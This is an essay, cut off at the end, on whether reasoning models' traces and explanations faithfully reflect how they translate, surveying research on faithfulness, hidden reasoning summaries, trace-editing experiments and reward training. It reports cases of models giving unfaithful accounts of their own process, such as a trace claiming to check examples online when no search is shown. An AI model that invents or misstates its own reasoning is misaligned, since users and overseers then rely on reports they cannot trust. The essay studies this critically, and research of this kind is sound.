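# Can reasoning models explain how they reached a translation? Faithfulness, invented justifications and what checking would take

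## What a translation explanation claims, and what would make it faithful

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do much of the world's machine translation. Many are reasoning models, which write intermediate text before giving a translation, including glosses of words, comparisons of alternatives and choices of phrasing. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. Some translation products also offer users an explanation of why a translation came out as it did.

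Both sorts of text read like accounts of how the translation was produced, whether or not they are. This matters because people often want translations into or out of languages they don't know well, and someone who doesn't know enough Spanish to judge a translation has little to go on except the explanation that comes with it.

### From source sentence to translation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network takes in the text so far (the instruction, the source sentence and however much of the translation already exists) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. If $x$ stands for the instruction plus the source sentence, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the translation, the probability of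 the whole translation is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

No step in this procedure produces a reason. The network's arithmetic makes one Spanish noun likelier than another, and the output is just the noun.

A reasoning model also writes token by token, but it writes a trace $r$ before the translation. Each token of the translation then depends on the trace as well, so each step becomes $P(y_i \mid x, r, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$. OpenAI tells developers that reasoning tokens take up room in the model's context window, the text it can draw on, even though nobody outside sees them. The trace can therefore influence the translation.

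But the formula also includes $x$, so the network can work straight from the source sentence and make little use of the trace. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) adopts a distinction from Paul and colleagues between the source's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through the trace. The formula allows any mixture of the two, and only experiments can show which mixture a given model has.

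### A chick's down

Bao and Carpuat had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, translate an English sentence containing the phrase "a chick's down" into Spanish. In its trace, the model maps the phrase to *plumilla*, a quill or pen nib, instead of *plumón*, down feathers. The finished translation also uses *plumilla*.

A dictionary shows that the mapping is wrong for Spanish. The translation still matches the trace, which anyone can check by comparing the two, even without knowing Spanish.

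It is much harder to tell whether the line in the trace *caused* the wrong word. The model may have written *plumilla* in its trace and then copied it. Or the network may associate "down" with *plumilla* so strongly that it would have produced the word without a trace, in which case one bad association led to both the trace and the translation. The text is identical either way, so distinguishing the two requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the output changes. Here, that would mean editing the trace and having the model translate again from the altered version. If someone replaces *plumilla* with *plumón* in the trace and the translation still has *plumilla*, the word didn't depend on the trace. If the translation changes, that shows the model will use a mapping when given one, which is a little weaker than showing that it needed the original. Deleting the line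 and seeing whether *plumilla* comes back would help test that.

Bao and Carpuat write that the error "propagates to the output", which sounds causal, but the figure shows only a match between the trace and the output. Their evidence on causation comes from replaying edited traces over many sentences.

*Plumilla* has the form of a diminutive of *pluma*, which means both feather and pen. The network may have assembled "little feather" from parts and produced a word that Spanish speakers use for something else, though this is a guess. If it's right, a trace that just equates the two phrases gives the result of the process and omits the part that went wrong.

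### What reaches the screen

Qwen3-8B's weights are available, so anyone can run the model and read every token it writes, including its trace. Users of the leading closed models see something other than the full trace.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. By default, Fable 5.2 and the other recent Claude models return no thinking text. Developers who opt in get a summary written by a different model. Anthropic says the summaries keep the key ideas and that summarizing prevents misuse. On several models, asking for the reasoning in the answer instead may lead to a refusal.

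OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning tokens of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and sends a summary only on request. Its guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The sample is in the first person, starts with "I'm looking at a straightforward question", and later discusses adding a hint of the city's charm to the answer. It reads like someone thinking aloud, so it's easy to forget that it summarizes other text.

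Google's arrangement is much the same. According to *Gemini thinking*, whose list of models includes Gemini 4 Argon, the default is to return only the final output, with optional thought summaries and an encrypted copy of the internal reasoning. In the edition for its Gemini 3 models, Google advised developers to study the summaries whenever a response disappoints, saying that they show how the model reached its conclusion. That is a claim about the faithfulness of a condensed version of the trace.

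In Bao and Carpuat's English–Spanish sample, Qwen3-8B wrote about 39 trace sentences for each sentence it translated. A summarizer must drop most of that, and could easily drop one line equating "down" with *plumilla*. So even a perfectly faithful trace can have an unfaithful summary, and a step missing from the summary may still have been in the trace. Showing only summaries also keeps outsiders from running the most direct experiment, which is to cut a line from the trace. Anthropic's servers ignore any text that a developer writes into a thinking block returned with its contents omitted.

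After the model has produced the Spanish sentence, a user can also ask why it says *plumilla*. The model's answer is an after-the-fact explanation, and its relation to the trace is even looser. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep available reasoning from earlier turns in context when they answer a follow-up, while their predecessors drop it. An older model therefore explains its translation using only the visible conversation.

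The prompts printed in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) illustrate the difference. One gives a model a reasoning trace and asks for a summary in under 250 words. Another gives it a question and a predicted answer, with no trace, and asks why the answer is correct. A two-sided version of the second prompt asks for reasons the answer might be correct and then for reasons it might be incorrect. A model can give both sets of reasons for the same answer. It might identify the real cause of the answer, particularly if the same model produced it. But the prompt contains no information about how the answer was produced, so the reader has no grounds for treating the explanation as a report of that process.

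### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the process that actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) took this distinction from earlier researchers and argued that the field kept blurring it. Either property can occur without the other. A reader with a little Spanish who knows that *pluma* means feather may find an explanation that cites *plumilla* entirely convincing, but this doesn't show that the word played any part in how the model reached its translation.

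Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning. A less dramatic equivalent in translation is an editor who accepts a wrong term because the note beside it sounded learned.

Under this definition, people can't grade an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already understood how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation, so a panel of judges ends up measuring plausibility. This applies to professional translators too. They can usefully say whether a note about *plumón* is good Spanish lexicography, but not whether it describes what the network did.

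The right answer cannot serve as the standard either, because it should be possible to assess explanations of wrong outputs in the same way as explanations of right ones. If the *plumilla* line did drive the translation, it is a faithful record of a mistake, even though it is false about Spanish. A trace could also be correct but unfaithful, if it accurately explained why *plumón* is right but the translation came directly from the source sentence and did not depend on that explanation.

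An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when content words were highlighted and would do better at their task, although the highlights have no connection to how the system decides. A translation tool whose notes turned vague whenever its output was bad would be useful for the same reason.

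There is no agreed formal test for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests researchers were using relied on three assumptions. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so their explanations should agree. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning. If a model explains its translation of "a chick's down" by texture and "a duckling's down" by regional usage, but uses the same Spanish noun for both, the explanations are suspect. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. This assumption is the basis for erasure tests, which remove whatever the explanation names as important and check whether the output changes. All three assumptions are more useful for showing that an explanation is unfaithful than for confirming that it is faithful.

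Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies, so it will always diverge from the real process somewhere, and a critic will always be able to find a counterexample. They propose assessing faithfulness by degree, which could vary by model and task or by region of the input. For example, a model's traces might reliably explain its choice of technical terms but not its word order.

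### Grounded, complete, checkable

Most of what goes wrong with translation explanations needs a few more words than these two.

A claim is *grounded* when the source text, the translation or an outside reference such as a dictionary supports it. Bao and Carpuat connect their error categories to this idea. Researchers who study automatic summaries worry about content that wasn't in the original document, and a trace can similarly contain a translation equivalence that doesn't exist. The *plumilla* mapping is ungrounded in this way.

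An explanation is *complete* when it mentions every factor that mattered to the output. Some definitions include this in faithfulness. *ReFIne* (2025), a training framework for reasoning models, requires a faithful trace to state all the conditions that influence the solution and to base later steps on those conditions, without unstated shortcuts. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites a definition by Barez and colleagues that requires procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness. By that account, current chain-of-thought methods often fail all three, though the finding is about reasoning in general, not translation. Completeness is worth keeping separate because an explanation can be right about one cause and omit the others. For example, the *plumilla* line may have mattered a great deal and still be one of several influences.

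Finally, a claim is *checkable* when there is a stated test that could show it false. "*Plumilla* means down feathers" is checkable with a dictionary. "The translation has *plumilla* because of this line in the trace" is checkable by replay, if the trace is available. "This sounds more natural to a Spanish reader" isn't checkable until someone specifies which readers, and how many would have to disagree.

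### The case for trusting the text

The best argument for traces is that the model writes them before the translation, so a trace could have been a cause of the translation, while an explanation written afterwards could not. Traces also show things that the translation alone doesn't, such as a second reading that the model wrote down and then discarded.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) build on this kind of observation in *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models*, a position paper written mostly by a team at Alibaba. They call reasoning models "more robust and interpretable" than earlier language models, and support this with two citations and sample traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese reasoning model. They do not test whether the translations depend on the traces, and they leave open how well a model can assess its own reasoning.

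One sample from Liu and colleagues shows DeepSeek-R1 translating 捕获的是猎人, which can mean either that the hunter did the capturing or that the hunter was captured. They count it as a success because the model considers both readings in its trace. But the model rejects the second reading on the grounds that Chinese would need the passive marker 被 for the hunter to be the one captured. Another example in the same paper undercuts that rule. A different model, given a photograph of a man with two dead tigers and the sentence 捕猎的是老虎, which has no 被, correctly translates it as saying that the tiger is the one being hunted. DeepSeek-R1's answer also differs slightly from its last decision in the trace. It settles on "The capturer is the hunter" but then answers "The one who captures is the hunter", a small mismatch, but one in a sample meant to illustrate interpretability.

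In a third sample, DeepSeek-R1 translates 普通に美味しい, a casual Japanese phrase for food that is better than expected, as "It's actually really good". The translation is fine, but the trace also contains the words "Checking examples online" and a description of the results. The prompt only asks for a translation, and nothing in the printed exchange shows a search taking place. On that evidence, this claim about the model's process is most likely invented.

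Earlier researchers described attention, a component of these networks that assigns weights to words, as "inherently interpretable", but later work cast doubt on whether the weights explained anything. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that inherent interpretability is a claim until someone proves it, and the same standard seems right for reasoning traces.

Companies make the claim too. Translated, a language company, says on the site for its translation system Lara that Lara "explains its translation choices". The evidence on the site is about the accuracy of the translations. Professional translators judged 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages, and at least two of three rated Lara's accurate in 82% of cases, compared with 80% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and 66% for Google Translate. These ratings don't show whether Lara's explanations are faithful, because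 a system could get the highest accuracy score and still invent its explanations.

Translated's launch announcement, *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), goes a little further. It links the explanations to a collection of 25 million translations by professionals, with corrections and the reasoning translators gave when they disagreed. That would be good material for learning what a translator's reasons sound like. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case, in which developers train a system on human-written explanations. In their view, the resulting explanations are mainly plausible, and nothing guarantees that they are faithful. The comparison may be unfair, because the announcement doesn't explain how Lara produces an explanation, but it also gives no evidence that Lara's explanations are faithful.

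One Lara feature explains only the source text. According to Translated's *Explaining words in context with Lara*, a user can select up to ten words and get a short explanation of what they mean in that sentence. For "down", it should give the meaning as feathers. The user can check the explanation against the sentence, and it doesn't cover why Lara later picked a Spanish word.

Google Translate has moved in the same direction. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, introduced an "ask" button for follow-up questions and an "understand" button that gives an overview of the nuances behind alternative translations. This overview is advice about when to use each expression. PhoneArena, a technology news site, described a test version of the same button as a way to see "the reasoning behind a specific translation". Google's announcement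 doesn't claim that the button shows this reasoning, but many users probably assume it does.

### Many right answers

Most methods for testing traces come from tasks with one correct answer, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A researcher corrupts the trace and checks whether the answer changes. The results are harder to interpret in translation, where "a chick's down" could become *el plumón de un polluelo* or *el plumón de un pollito*, and a thirty-word sentence has a great many acceptable versions. If the wording changes after an edit to the trace, the edit may have caused the change, or the model may simply have varied its wording, as it does whenever it translates the same thing twice. A good translation doesn't confirm the reasoning either, since a model can reach one in many ways. Bao and Carpuat also see an opportunity in translation, because a trace states many decisions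 and each can be checked against the output, which isn't possible with a single multiple-choice answer.

Having many right answers also complicates the measurement of quality, for which researchers mostly rely on automatic scores.

| Score | What it computes | Better is |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap of one- to four-word sequences with a human reference translation, with a penalty for brevity; 0 to 100 | Higher |
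| COMET | Prediction by a neural network trained on human quality judgments, from source, translation and reference; usually about 0 to 1, or times 100 | Higher |
| XCOMET | A successor to COMET that also marks likely error spans and their severity; 0 to 1 | Higher |
| MetricX | Prediction by a neural network from Google of how bad the errors are; 0 to 25 | Lower |

Some versions of the neural scores work without a reference translation, but when there is one, it can mislead. Liu and colleagues describe a Chinese sentence with the reference "The orchard worker in the orchard is harvesting." DeepSeek-R1's "The orchard farmers are harvesting" got a COMET score of 0.7748, and a longer version from DeepSeek-V3, which added "currently" and "the fruits", got 0.8039. Liu and colleagues thought R1's translation was probably better.

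The *plumilla* sentence comes from FLORES, a test set of about 3,000 English sentences from Wikimedia sites, professionally translated first into some 100 languages and later into about 200. Because every language has the same sentences, researchers can compare languages with very different amounts of text available for training. They usually have a model translate part of FLORES and average one of the scores above. This average doesn't measure anything about the trace, and correcting a single noun such as *plumilla* may barely change it.

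## Where translation reasoning comes from, and whether the translation needs it

The web contains a lot of worked mathematics, because a proof is a written list of steps, but translations are almost never published with the reasoning behind them. A bilingual website gives only the two texts. Researchers who want a model to reason before it translates therefore have to create the reasoning, often starting from an existing translation. Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, suggest that the shortage of real examples may be one reason why reasoning does so little for translation.

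### Reasons for a known answer

A common method uses two models. The larger one, the teacher, receives a source sentence, its finished translation and a guide to the steps it should imitate. In Zebaze and colleagues' prompt, the teacher must imagine being a student translating the sentence and write a "self-reflective description", in the present tense, of how to get from the source to the given translation. The researchers then train a smaller model, the student, to write this description followed by the translation.

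The six guides they tried come from He and colleagues, who based them on strategies that human translators use. One is back-translation, in which the translator translates the sentence, translates the result back, compares that with the original, and adjusts the translation if the meaning has drifted. But a teacher that follows this guide can't adjust the translation, because the prompt has already fixed it, so the check can only confirm it.

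Zebaze and colleagues worked mainly on English to Xhosa, for which there is little training text. In their training pairs, a language model wrote the Xhosa first and a machine then translated it into English. The trace describes a student translating from English to Xhosa, even though the actual translation went the other way.

A trace like this is an after-the-fact explanation, even though it comes before the translation in the training data. Much of it may still be correct, such as a remark about a Xhosa noun prefix. But it isn't a record of how the translation was produced, and the teacher had no such record to work from.

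The student could still come to use the trace. When it translates a new sentence, nobody supplies the translation, so it writes the trace first. Training also encourages it to use the trace. The teacher is given the translation and will tend to quote it, so the translation's words often appear in the trace just before the student has to produce them, and networks easily learn to copy. A trace that started as a justification could therefore become a cause. But the student can't learn from these traces how to find the right word without being given it, because the teacher never had to do that.

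In the experiment, the student model, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, scored about half a BLEU point and half a MetricX point worse with all six guides than when trained on bare sentence pairs. A different teacher gave the same result.

### Drafts and stock sentences

Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, built their traces from actual drafts. They had Command A Translate, a translation model from Cohere, produce four successive versions of each document: a rough draft, a version focused on accuracy, a version focused on fluency, and a final text. The model wrote each new version with the earlier ones in view, so the sequence in the trace is accurate.

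For the prose between the drafts, the researchers wrote a handful of connecting sentences for each step and had software insert one at random, to suggest what they call a "natural thinking flow". One begins "My attention here is on adequacy". In another, the writer says they will now rework the challenging parts. Because the choice is random, the sentence carries no information about the document it appears in.

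The trace revisits only some sentences, which it describes as "challenging". The researchers selected these using MetricX, a program that scores translations, choosing sentences whose score improved by at least one point between the draft and a later version. The trace is written in the first person, as if the translator had noticed that these sentences were hard, and never mentions the scoring.

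Rajaee and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same kind of translations without reasoning, filling its thinking block with one of ten stock lines, such as "The text looks simple enough, so I'll go straight to the translation." But they had selected their 28,000 training documents from 320,000 because redrafting noticeably improved the translations. If the comparison model was trained on the same documents, as the description implies, it learned to describe texts selected for being hard as easy. This is harmless in a control condition, but a user who read the line in a product would take it for an assessment of the text.

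### What a reward can select for

Many developers follow this imitation stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this can weed out false reasoning depends on what the program scores.

Zebaze and colleagues used a method called GRPO. For each source sentence the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, each consisting of a trace $r_i$ and a translation $y_i$. Each attempt gets a reward $R$, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

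$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \operatorname{mean}(R(y_1), \dots, R(y_G))}{\operatorname{std}(R(y_1), \dots, R(y_G))}$$

If $A_i$ is positive, training raises the probability of every token in the attempt, including the trace. But $r_i$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Suppose two attempts arrive at *plumón*, one after a correct remark about Spanish and the other after nonsense. They get the same reward, and training reinforces both. The reward favours traces that lead to better translations, but it cannot favour a true account over a false one that is equally useful.

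The rewards were based on overlap with a reference translation or on neural quality scores. Models that wrote traces got an additional reward for continuing to write them. All versions gained about 1.3 BLEU and their ranking stayed the same, with the model trained on the teacher's explanations still trailing the one trained on translation pairs alone.

*The Price of Reasoning* (2026) also applied the same method to legal translation, without restricting the traces. Qwen3.5's traces became up to 70% shorter, but reasoning still improved the translations. This suggests that much of the original reasoning contributed little to translation quality.

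### Turning the reasoning off

Some models let developers switch reasoning off, which makes it easy to test whether translation needs it. Zebaze and colleagues had six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, translate FLORES sentences from English into ten languages. In one condition, the model could write up to 3,500 tokens of reasoning. In the other, the prompt ended with an empty, closed thinking block, so the model went straight to the translation.

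Translation scores were nearly the same with and without reasoning, and slightly better without it. Differences were usually under half a point on MetricX's 25-point scale, where lower is better. Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote *plumilla*, scored 2.15 into Spanish with reasoning and 2.03 without it. A few gaps were larger. With reasoning, the 32B model scored more than a point worse in Kazakh, and the smallest model scored 22.86 in Czech, compared with 13.60 without it.

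Rajaee and colleagues tested bigger models on nine language pairs from WMT24++, a set of English texts with professional translations into 55 languages and dialects. By XCOMET, times 100, all four did worse on average with reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 |

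DeepSeek-R1's drop is very uneven across target languages. The model lost less than a point when translating into French and Russian, while Japanese, Korean and Chinese account for about two thirds of the total loss. Chinese had the largest drop, at 70.4 against 79.3. Slightly worse word choices seem unlikely to explain so large a loss in Chinese for a Chinese model. I think a mechanical failure, such as stray text in the output, is likelier than bad reasoning, but the paper doesn't break the scores down far enough to tell.

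### Counting alternatives

Rajaee and colleagues attribute the poor results to the structure of the traces. Reasoning models often try an approach to a mathematics problem, find that it fails and go back, but when translating, the models in the study mostly cut the text into segments and translated each one once. As an indicator of backtracking, the researchers counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which reasoning models tend to write when they change approach. Command A Reasoning averaged 1.56 per trace, DeepSeek-R1 0.107, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.012 and Claude 4 Opus 0.006.

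The two lowest figures, for Claude and Gemini, may be misleading. Anthropic and Google give outside developers summaries of the reasoning, and these probably omit words like "Wait". If the researchers counted words in summaries, the figures don't show how often the models considered alternatives. The figures for the two open-weight models don't have this problem.

Even in a full trace, counting cue words can miss comparisons that the model words differently. Rajaee and colleagues print a DeepSeek-R1 trace, for an English news item about the US budget, in which neither cue word appears. The trace does contain the remark that *a publiquement déclaré* sounds more natural than literal translations, and a similar one about *reporter l'échéance*. These remarks read like the results of a comparison, but the trace never gives the literal versions. Either the model weighed them without writing them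 down, or it only wrote the kind of sentence that usually follows a comparison. Neither counting cue words nor reading the trace can show which happened.

The same trace includes a plan to keep the term "continuing resolution" in English and add a French explanation in parentheses. The translation has the English term and the abbreviation "CR" but no French explanation. Most other phrases in the trace reappear in the translation.

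The researchers also had Command A Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 translate using traces from all four models. Neither model got notably worse. DeepSeek-R1 improved with traces from Claude, the strongest translator of the four, but Command A Reasoning did not.

This result has several possible explanations. Command A Reasoning may have made little use of the borrowed traces, or they may have pointed to much the same wording it would have produced anyway. DeepSeek-R1's improvement suggests that it did use them, but it also translated much better with no reasoning, so removing its own trace may explain much of the improvement. If the text from Claude was a summary, the experiment didn't transfer Claude's reasoning.

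### Which part of a trace helps

Zebaze and colleagues did find traces that improved the student. They came from prompting methods that make a model translate in stages, for example by extracting keywords, drafting several versions and choosing among them. Training on traces from the best of these methods improved the student by up to 3.5 BLEU and 2 MetricX points compared with training on translation pairs alone.

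They suspected that the drafts were responsible, because some drafts were better than the official translation the student was learning from. To check, they used a quality-estimation program to pick the best version of each sentence from the official translation and the drafts. They then trained a student on the source and this best version, with no trace. For the four methods whose traces contain full drafts, this student beat the one trained on the traces. Picking the best version across all the methods raised the score of the student trained without traces from about 14 BLEU to 18.

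The fifth method's traces helped even though they contain translations of only short fragments of the sentence, none of which could replace the official translation. So a useful trace doesn't need a complete draft, but it does seem to need some translation. Zebaze and colleagues conclude that traces gave no benefit without full or partial translations in them, and that these translations accounted for all of the improvement.

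Rajaee and colleagues disagree with part of this because their structured traces helped. Training with these traces raised Command A Reasoning's XCOMET score from 77.3 to 82.0. But the comparison model with the stock lines reached 81.5, so 4.2 of the 4.7 points came from training on good translations and 0.5 from the traces. The researchers think a human reader would notice a half-point difference.

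The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the structured traces are made of drafts. In another experiment, Rajaee and colleagues kept the structured traces but replaced the final translations with weaker ones. The structured traces' advantage over ordinary reasoning traces grew from 0.4 points with the original translations to 1.0 with Command A Reasoning's and 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's. One would expect this if the advantage came from the drafts, since they came from the stronger translation model and were now better than the final translations.

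This result is awkward for anyone who reads a trace as an explanation, because it is good evidence that drafts matter, at least in training, but no evidence that the reasons given for them do. A model could depend heavily on its second draft without using the sentence that explains why that draft reads more naturally.

### Where reasoning helps

Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, varied how much reasoning 12 models could write when translating literary, medical and deliberately ambiguous texts, among others. General-purpose models improved a little as reasoning increased from none to about 100 tokens, and hardly at all after that. Most stopped by themselves at around 600 tokens even when they had room for 2,000. Forcing them to continue by inserting the word "wait" lowered 55 of 64 scores.

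More reasoning did improve scores in two situations. One involved DRT, a set of models trained on literary sentences full of similes and metaphors. On similar sentences, DRT's scores rose with the amount of reasoning up to about 500 tokens, where the models stopped on their own. On whole literary documents, they kept writing until they reached the limit, but their scores did not consistently improve.

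The other was self-correction, in which Li and colleagues showed Qwen3 models their own first translation and asked for a better one. Without reasoning, the mid-sized models often failed to improve the translation or made it worse. With 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning, they improved it fairly reliably, though some of the gains were small. When the grader had a reference translation, all the 8B model's scores were within about half a point of each other on a 100-point scale.

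That may not carry over to other people's drafts. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had models revise human translations into 54 languages and language varieties. Two Qwen3 models revised slightly worse with reasoning than without it, while two of Google's Gemma 4 models revised slightly better.

Marmonier and colleagues also had the models translate from scratch, and all four did slightly better with reasoning. Qwen3-32B improved from 6.65 to 6.25 on MetricX, and the larger Gemma 4 model from 3.58 to 3.32. The Zebaze paper, which two of these researchers also worked on, found no such benefit for Qwen3. However, Marmonier and colleagues used different texts and languages, included the whole document around the passage in each prompt, and explicitly encouraged or forbade reasoning.

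Reasoning could plausibly help when a translation depends on context. In French, "it" becomes *il* or *elle* depending on the gender of a noun that may be in the previous sentence, so a line in the trace that identifies the noun could help the model choose the right pronoun. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on English–French sentence pairs built around such pronouns and around words that should be translated consistently. Prompts that asked for reasoning helped the best models, which could then tell a correct translation from a plausible wrong one about 90% of the time. Models that were already good gained the most. This benefit would largely not show up in tests made of isolated sentences.

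### The models of late 2026

The first well-known competition result in favour of reasoning came from the 2025 contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which covered 30 language pairs. According to Slator's *Study Finds Generic Reasoning Can Hurt AI Translation*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in most of them and was the only entrant with reasoning enabled. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also differed from its rivals in size, training data and nearly everything else, and the contest didn't include the same model with reasoning switched off.

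*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, November 2026) makes that comparison for ten newer models. It tests each with reasoning off and on, using FLORES, the texts from WMT's 2026 contest and a set of minority languages of China. All ten had higher averages with reasoning. The table gives five models' results on the WMT texts, from two scoring methods in which a language model grades the translation out of 100.

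| Model | TransRubric, off | TransRubric, on | GEMBA, off | GEMBA, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 89.5 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.7 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 66.1 |

Reasoning clearly improves the scores, but the size of the gain is uncertain. TransRubric is Tencent's own method and averages the grades of two models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also gets the highest TransRubric average of any system in the report, which is a reason to trust the smaller GEMBA gains more. On the minority languages, the two methods give conflicting results on whether there was a gain. Gemma 4 31B went from 50.7 to 73.1 on TransRubric but from 55.4 to 55.3 on GEMBA.

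Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *M-GATE*. They had models translate difficult English sentences into 29 languages and back, and found that reasoning reliably improved the result. This method doesn't need graders who know languages such as Kinyarwanda, but it can miss errors that are reversed in the back-translation. For example, a model that mistranslates "down" as *plumilla* and then translates *plumilla* back as "down" gets full marks.

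The scoring methods may partly explain why earlier tests found that reasoning made no difference or did harm. In WMT's 2026 comparison of scoring methods, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, the largest XCOMET model agreed with human graders less well than chrF, which only counts shared strings of characters. Current language models agreed with the graders much better than either. Rajaee and colleagues relied entirely on a smaller XCOMET model. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, also drops XCOMET and MetricX because they no longer track human judgment well. It calls WMT24++ mostly "solved", and reasoning has few errors to fix on an easy test.

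Scoring can't fully explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also used a language model as a grader and still saw little benefit beyond the first hundred tokens. The newer models may reason about translation more usefully. Nobody seems to have rerun the old models with the new graders, which would help separate these explanations.

Longer reasoning traces don't guarantee a better translation. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) found that they were associated with better scores for one small Qwen3 model, but that the relationship was weak or negative for a DeepSeek model and K2-Think-V2.

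A model can also translate very well without a reasoning trace. Tencent's own 30B model, trained specifically for translation, runs without reasoning and averaged 88.5 on TransRubric, below GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning (92.1) but above the large general-purpose model GLM-5.3 with reasoning (84.2). Extra computation can also go into drafting and selection instead of explanation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to WMT's 2026 contest, in which people evaluate the systems. Models wrote a series of revised translations and then voted on them in pairs. This uses a lot of computation but never requires the models to explain why one wording is better.

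### What an average can hide

The equal averages in the Qwen3 results don't show that the model ignores its trace. If reasoning improved a hundred translations and worsened another hundred by the same amount, the average would stay the same, even though the trace had determined the wording of all two hundred.

Results from Li and colleagues include a small example of such cancellation. They ran Grok-3-Mini, a closed model from xAI, at low and high reasoning effort. By one measure, high effort scored 0.45 points higher than low effort on sentences with ambiguous words and 0.78 points lower on sentences with ambiguous grammar. Across all the datasets, it scored 0.06 points lower.

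Switching reasoning off also puts Qwen3 in a different mode, so the experiment shows how well it translates in that mode. When the model does produce a trace, its translation may still depend on it, even if the model could have translated as well without one. Equal averages therefore support only the claim that, on these texts and by these scores, the model doesn't need to reason to translate as well as it does.

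The same caution applies to the newer models, whose averages rise. Something about writing the trace helps them, but it could be the stated reasons, the drafts, or just the extra computation from generating more tokens.

A sentence-by-sentence comparison would be more informative than either average. Zebaze and colleagues had their models always pick the most likely token, so chance has almost no effect on the wording, and anyone could count how many translations are identical in the two modes. But testing whether a particular line of the trace affected the translation requires editing that line and leaving the rest unchanged.

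## Three levels at which a stated justification can be wrong

Researchers have to find a faulty line in a trace before they can test it by editing it. Bao and Carpuat of the University of Maryland devised a procedure to check each sentence of a trace against the source text, the rest of the trace and the finished translation. They ran it on 1,400 translations by two small models, then asked bilingual specialists whether a sample of the errors it found were real.

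### Misreading, contradiction and departure

In their example of a misreading, the trace interprets "bug" in "The bug crashed the whole system" as a living organism and selects "bacteria" as the translation. The same category covers false equivalences between the languages, such as *plumilla*.

A trace can also contradict itself. In the second example, the model translates "bank" as *el banco*, a financial institution, then switches to *la orilla*, the edge of a river, after noting the word "river". It later returns to *el banco* "as decided earlier", with no mention of having reversed that decision.

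In the third example, the output differs from the trace. The trace's chosen translation of "pretending to listen" is *haciendo como si estuviera escuchándonos*, along with a statement of confidence in this phrasing. The final translation has *haciéndose pasar por si estuviera escuchándonos*, an incorrect mix of the chosen phrase and *hacerse pasar por* ("to pose as someone").

Bao and Carpuat don't attribute these examples to either model, and the examples seem to be invented illustrations. Still, they show that the three levels have different implications for faithfulness. A trace that mistakes the bug for an organism may accurately record how the model came to write about bacteria. A contradictory trace may record a process that went back and forth. But when the translation differs from the trace's last decision, something other than the stated reasons must have shaped the wording.

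Real traces are harder to sort. In the DeepSeek-R1 trace from Rajaee and colleagues, the model plans to explain "continuing resolution" in French, but the translation has no such explanation, which looks like a departure. However, the model also proposes wording with only the abbreviation "CR" in the parentheses, as in the translation, and ends the trace by ruling out translator's notes. One could equally call this a contradiction, or a plan that the model dropped before translating.

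### Right answer, wrong reason

Bao and Carpuat also combine the state of the reasoning with the state of the translation:

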